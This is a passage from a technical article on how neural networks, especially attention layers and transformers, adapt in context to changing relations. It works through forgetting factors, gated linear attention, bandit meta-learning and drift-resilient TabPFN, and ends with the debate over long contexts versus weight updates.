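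More layers can take more steps. The first layer can also calculate its prediction for each example and subtract it from yᵢ, leaving the remaining errors for the second layer to fit. For the pairs (1, 1.8), (−1, −1.8) and (2, 3.6) with η = 0.1, the first layer estimates the weight as 1.08, the second brings the total to 1.51, and the third to 1.68. Each layer removes 60% of the remaining gap to 1.8.

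*Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) reports that von Oswald and colleagues constructed attention weights that carry out gradient descent steps, and found that ordinary training on regression examples led to similar weights. So gradient descent can find a network that itself performs gradient descent on its input. This is good evidence for small linear-attention models on linear problems. It is less clear how large language models, which use softmax attention and many other components, learn from examples.

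A language model may not always learn the relation from the examples in its prompt. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers replaced the correct labels in a prompt with random ones. On classification and multiple-choice tasks, accuracy often fell only modestly. The model had probably used the examples to identify the kind of task and the possible answers, but had learned the relation itself in training. High accuracy with examples in the prompt is therefore weak evidence of tracking. A better test uses labels that contradict the trained relation, as the new regime does in the one-input example.

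### The limits set by the training tasks

The fair test of Chollet's claim was to train a network on regimes with ρ between 0.5 and 0.9 and then change ρ to −0.8. The correct weight, 1 + ρ, is between 1.5 and 1.9 in training and 0.2 afterwards. The result depends on which rule the network has learned.

If all values between 1.5 and 1.9 were equally common in training, the best possible rule for the training tasks never uses a weight below 1.5. It treats examples that suggest a weight of 0.2 as the result of chance, because that weight never occurred in training. A network that had learned this rule perfectly would fail the test however many new examples it received.

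A simpler rule does nearly as well in training and much better afterwards. It combines the average training weight, 1.7, with the least-squares estimate from the n examples in the input, and gives the examples a share of

n / (n + 37.5).

The 37.5 is the noise variance (about 0.5 on average in training) divided by the variance of the training weights (0.0133). After the change, this rule gives a weight of about 1.18 with 20 new examples, 0.44 with 200 and 0.23 with 2,000. A network that had learned this rule would eventually pass, but it would adapt slowly because its training tasks covered a narrow range.

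The variety of tasks in training can affect what kind of in-context learner results, as Raventós and others found for regression tasks in work that Rød and colleagues cite. An engineer who expects large changes would probably do better to train on a wider range of regimes than past data contain, even if some are invented.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, observed this dependence on training tasks in bandit problems. They trained small recurrent networks to choose between two options that paid out with different probabilities, then froze the weights. Each network received its last choice and the resulting reward as inputs. When the researchers removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

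Some networks were trained on problems where the two probabilities always added up to 1, so each result also gave information about the option not chosen. These networks did better than others on new problems of that kind but worse when the two probabilities were independent, because the procedure they had learned relied on the probabilities adding up to 1.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, studied a way to correct for such differences without retraining. The temperature τ divides the attention scores before the layer converts them into shares. In their simplified attention layer, the expected error has the form

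F/τ² − H/τ + constant,

which is lowest at τ = 2F/H. Noisier examples increase F and leave H unchanged. If extra noise doubled F, the best temperature would double too, and the layer's predictions would become half as large.

They also report gains for two pretrained language models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, when some examples in the prompt were noisy. But calculating the best temperature requires knowing the new conditions, including the distribution of the new weights. The relation also stays the same within each prompt, so the method addresses a mismatch between training and use, not a change partway through the input.

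### The lag after a change of regime

When a relation changes partway through the input, the old examples become misleading. Suppose the input contains 20 examples from ρ = 0.8, where the right weight is 1.8, followed by k examples from ρ = −0.8, where it is 0.2. Leaving noise aside, a plain average of what the examples indicate is

(20 × 1.8 + k × 0.2) / (20 + k).

After 20 new examples, this is 1.0, exactly halfway. It takes 21 for the average to lie nearer the new value.

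With a forgetting factor of 0.8, the new examples outweigh the old ones once

1 − 0.8ᵏ > 0.8ᵏ(1 − 0.8²⁰),

which first happens at k = 4. The table also gives the expected squared error of predictions with each estimate, again without the noise in the estimate itself.

| New examples | Plain average | Error | Forgetting factor 0.8 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 2.92 | 1.80 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 2.14 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
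| 10 | 1.27 | 1.50 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 21 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Forgetting older examples leaves more noise in the estimate. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, noise is reduced only about as much as in a plain average of (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 examples, however long the input. If each example gives an estimate with a noise variance of 1, the variance of the result stays at about 0.11, compared with 0.02 for a plain average of 41 examples. The step size in LMS controls the same trade-off between following changes and reducing noise.

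The plain average adapts more slowly when the history is longer. After 1,000 examples from the old regime, it needs 1,001 from the new one, while the forgetting factor still needs four. So a longer context helps a network follow a changing relation only if the network has learned to discount or ignore outdated examples.

Rød and colleagues tested whether small transformers learn to follow a change of function within a prompt without training on such changes. Each training prompt contained examples of only one function, either linear or quadratic, with two inputs and two randomly chosen weights. Each test prompt gave up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, and the network had to predict another value of the quadratic function.

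Predictions got worse with more linear examples at the start and improved with more quadratic examples, though by smaller and smaller amounts. With no linear examples, the error was almost zero after more than two quadratic ones. That is about as good as possible, because the examples had no noise and two are enough to determine two weights. A learner that recognized the switch could have recovered just as quickly by discarding the linear examples. The transformers did not recover that quickly, and earlier examples also made predictions worse when the quadratic ones came first.

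The order of training mattered. Networks that trained on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest from linear examples. But they were much worse at recovering from quadratic examples, so their apparent resilience probably came from a bias toward quadratic functions. Networks that saw both kinds in random order throughout training recovered least, and those that trained on linear functions and then on a mixture were in between.

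Each training prompt contained a single function, so using all the examples was the right rule during training. The experiment shows that a network can learn to adapt to a new task without learning to abandon an old one. It does not test whether transformers would learn to abandon old tasks if they were trained on prompts where the function changes partway through, and the networks were far smaller than commercial language models.

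### Attention with a forgetting factor

Qin and colleagues studied gated linear attention, which builds a forgetting factor λ into the layer itself:

Sᵢ = λSᵢ₋₁ + vᵢkᵢᵀ, with output oᵢ = Sᵢqᵢ.

At λ = 1 this is ordinary linear attention. In full versions, the network uses the input to compute how much to forget, but Qin and colleagues used a single constant λ to make the analysis possible.

In their model of drift, each label is yᵢ = wᵢ·xᵢ, with no noise, and the right weights change by

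wᵢ = γwᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ,

where γ is at most 1 and eᵢ is a random step. For γ < 1, old weights gradually lose their connection with the present ones. They proved that training a one-layer network from a suitable starting point leads to the best weights for a given λ and γ, and derived the resulting error.

The best forgetting factor is below 1. A simple argument gives its approximate value when the prompt is long and x has many dimensions. An example from i steps ago has a correlation of γⁱ with the current weights, and most of the noise in the estimate comes from the other dimensions of x. The reduction in error compared with predicting zero is then proportional to

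(1 − λ²) / (1 − λγ)²,

which is largest at λ = γ. At γ = 0.95, a factor of 0.8 gives up about 39% of the reduction and a factor of 0.99 about 45%. At λ = 1 the reduction vanishes as the prompt grows, because the layer averages over so many outdated weights that they cancel out. With fewer dimensions or a shorter prompt, the best λ can differ from γ. In experiments with ten inputs and 100 examples, the choice of λ mattered as predicted, and extra layers reduced the error further.

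Qin and colleagues also report lower errors for the gated layer than for LMS and RLS, but they fixed the step size of LMS at 0.01 and the forgetting factor of RLS at 0.98 in advance. With these settings, both algorithms adapt too slowly for most of the drifts tested. The last column below is the long-run error of always predicting zero, calculated from the drift model as 10 × 0.01/(1 − γ²).

| γ | LMS | RLS | Always zero |
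|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.925 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| 0.975 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 2.03 |

At γ = 0.95, both filters are only slightly better than predicting a constant. A Kalman filter with the correct settings would do much better. Each noise-free example determines the weights along one of ten directions, so the uncertainty P in each direction settles near the solution of P = 0.95² × 0.9P + 0.01. This gives P = 0.053 and a total error of about 0.53. So the comparison shows that a trained layer can beat a badly tuned filter, but not whether it can match a well-tuned one. Training does have the advantage that it can fit the layer to a kind of drift from many example sequences, so nobody has to write down the drift model.

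The language experiments provide little evidence about drift. Qin and colleagues replaced GPT-2's attention layers and tested the model on the sentiment of film reviews and on logical relations between sentences. With λ = 0.9, the gated version was clearly more accurate than plain linear attention on the reviews. They attribute this gain to the model's ability to adapt to changes in real-world data. But they imposed no change within the prompts, and "positive" meant the same in the first example as in the last. The gain must have another cause, perhaps that forgetting leaves the memory less crowded.

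A constant λ also stays tuned to the speed of change in the training data. If γ fell from 0.95 to 0.8 after deployment, the layer would keep averaging over examples that were no longer very informative.

### Learning to judge the speed of change

A network can avoid this problem if its training includes different speeds of change and its input reveals the current one. Wang and colleagues tested this with another bandit problem. Two options paid out with probabilities p and 1 − p. During each episode of 100 choices, p jumped to new values, rarely in some episodes and often in others. The network had to infer from its rewards which kind of episode it was in.

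With its weights frozen, the recurrent network did better than two standard bandit algorithms. It also beat the Rescorla–Wagner rule, V ← V + α(reward − V), with its best fixed step size, 0.5. To find out how, the researchers fitted that rule to the network's choices in each block of episodes. The fitted step size was higher where p changed often. Training had therefore produced a learning rule that adjusts its own speed, much as IDBD does for linear models.

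The training data included both speeds of change, so the result shows interpolation at most. It would be harder for the network to recognize a third, much faster kind of episode, or one in which p followed a slow cycle.

Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, have the strongest theoretical result. They prove that a transformer with fixed weights can have a dynamic regret of order

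min{√(JT), Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T},

apart from logarithmic factors. T is the number of rounds, Δ is the total change in the rewards, and J is one more than the number of changes. This is the best possible rate for such problems. With four changes in 1,000 rounds, the first term is about 71, or 0.07 per round, leaving out constants.

The proof constructs a transformer that imitates an existing algorithm with two protections against change. One part of the network restricts the algorithm to recent windows of data, with lengths chosen partly at random. Another part checks whether the rewards have become inconsistent with earlier estimates and, if so, clears the memory and starts again. The networks of Rød and colleagues lacked this second mechanism.

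The conditions are demanding. The training data must come from an expert algorithm that already handles change, and the number of training sequences must be at least of order T³ log T. For 1,000 rounds, that is about seven billion, multiplied by an unknown constant. The allowed approximation error of T⁻³ leads to a layer width of about ten trillion in Chen and colleagues' construction. Much smaller networks may also work, since the proof shows only that these numbers are sufficient. Chen and colleagues say that modern language models readily meet both requirements, but the 1,000-round example doesn't support this for the width.

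Their experiments used an ordinary 16-layer transformer. In one test, rewards had the form

(a·w + noise) × cos(2πbt),

so the best action became the worst whenever the cosine changed sign. The network trained on cycles of 200, 100, 67 and 50 rounds, then faced cycles of 56 and 40 rounds with its weights fixed. It matched or beat the expert algorithms. The 56-round cycle lies inside the trained range and the 40-round cycle only a little outside it. A network could also do well by recognizing the cosine and predicting the next reversal, which the other algorithms were not designed to do.

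In a second test, rewards jumped to a higher level during two periods of 50 rounds, although training had included only the lower level. This test differs more from the training data than the first did, but if all rewards rise together, the best action stays the same and a learner can ignore the jump. Neither test therefore shows that the network can follow a kind of change that was absent from its training.

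### Changes unlike those in training

An engineer can supply the rule by which a fixed model adapts to an unfamiliar regime. *LISA* (Candañedo, 2026) does this for time series. A frozen model first predicts each value in the recent history, where the true values are known. The method then finds past moments similar to the present one, averages the model's errors at those moments and adds that average to the new prediction.

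In the one-input example, the frozen prediction for x₁ = 1 is 1.8. If recent examples with x₁ near 1 had an average y of 0.2, the average error is −1.6, and adding it to the frozen prediction gives a corrected prediction of 0.2. The correction works for any size of change because it doesn't rely on assumptions about which relations are likely.

Candañedo trained the model on the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion, and tested it with different constants in the equations. The method improved on the frozen model and often helped most when the dynamics had changed. In this test, all the recent history came from the system with the new constants. If the history included the change, errors from before the change would weaken the correction.

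The opposite approach is to put as many kinds of drift as possible into the training data. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) did this in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*. TabPFN is a transformer that takes a whole table of labelled records together with new, unlabelled ones, and predicts the labels of the new ones in one pass without changing its weights. It is trained only on artificial tables, which a program generates in very large numbers from random structural causal models, and it learns to predict the labels hidden in each table.

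In the drift-resilient version, the causal models change over time, and a second causal model controls how their parameters change. The network receives the time of each record and is trained to predict later records from earlier ones, so it can learn which changes tend to continue. Its accuracy averaged 74.4% across 18 artificial and real datasets, compared with 68.8% for the best of the other methods, which included tree ensembles and the original TabPFN.

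This gain is large compared with the small improvements from adding timestamps to networks on TabReD, though the datasets differ and the two results aren't directly comparable. The network also needs no labels from the later period, so it has to extrapolate, in a direction it learned from its artificial training tables. If the weight on x₁ has been falling and could either keep falling or rise again in a cycle, the network will favour whichever pattern was more common among the artificial drifts that fit the data so far. The real tables weren't in its training data, but its success on them depends on their drifts resembling those the program generates.

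### Context or weights

There is a public dispute about whether long contexts make weight updates unnecessary in language models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case for updates in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice, while a language model starts each session with the same abilities. It may pick up a user's preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends.

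Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next student. Nobody learns to play from the instructions, however good they become. He expected written summaries of earlier sessions to have the same weakness, especially for skills that are hard to put into words.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a different view in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He thought learning on the job might not turn out to be a barrier, because broad training already gives a model much of what a new employee has to learn, and a million-token context can hold as much as a person reads in days or weeks. He regarded longer contexts as an engineering problem and expected progress on continual learning within a year or two.

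Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, took a view closer to Patel's in an October 2025 interview. He described the context as a working memory and the weights as a hazy recollection of the training data. He said that people seem to transfer some of the day's experience into long-term memory during sleep, and that language models have no equivalent.

Keeping a long history in context takes a lot of memory. A transformer with ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every token in every layer. A hypothetical but realistic model with 60 layers, storing 2,048 numbers per token in each layer at two bytes per number, needs about 0.25 megabytes per token, or 246 gigabytes for a million tokens. All users share the weights, but each user with a separate history needs their own store. Linear attention keeps the store at a fixed size, but the stored items then begin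 to overlap.

Old material in the stored history can also interfere with new material. Rød and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Coleman and others, who gave the language model Vicuna-13B short stories with questions that it could answer perfectly when each story was presented alone. With eight stories in the same context, accuracy fell to about 75%. Summarizing the earlier stories did not prevent the decline, but deleting the oldest ones stabilized accuracy. Vicuna is old and small by current standards, so the size of this effect probably doesn't apply to newer models. Still, the result suggests that how well a model uses its context is worth testing, as well as how much fits into it.

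Patel and Amodei mostly argue about accumulating knowledge, which is a different problem from tracking a changing relation. A short context is often enough for tracking because old examples lose their value. In the random-step example, the best window contained only 17 labels, and a million more would not have helped. A frozen model with a suitable learning rule and prompt feedback could track such a relation without weight updates, thereby avoiding catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity.

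In an employee's first year, on the other hand, much of what they learn stays true, such as how a company's systems work and which mistakes to avoid. A larger store is valuable for this kind of knowledge, and Patel's objection is strongest here. If a task requires a procedure that training never produced, examples in the context may not be enough to create it, just as the best rule for weights between 1.5 and 1.9 never reaches 0.2. Weight updates can change the procedure itself. It would be reasonable to keep recent, changeable relations in the context and periodically move lasting knowledge into the weights, using replay to protect earlier knowledge. An engineer would still need a way to tell which relations will last.
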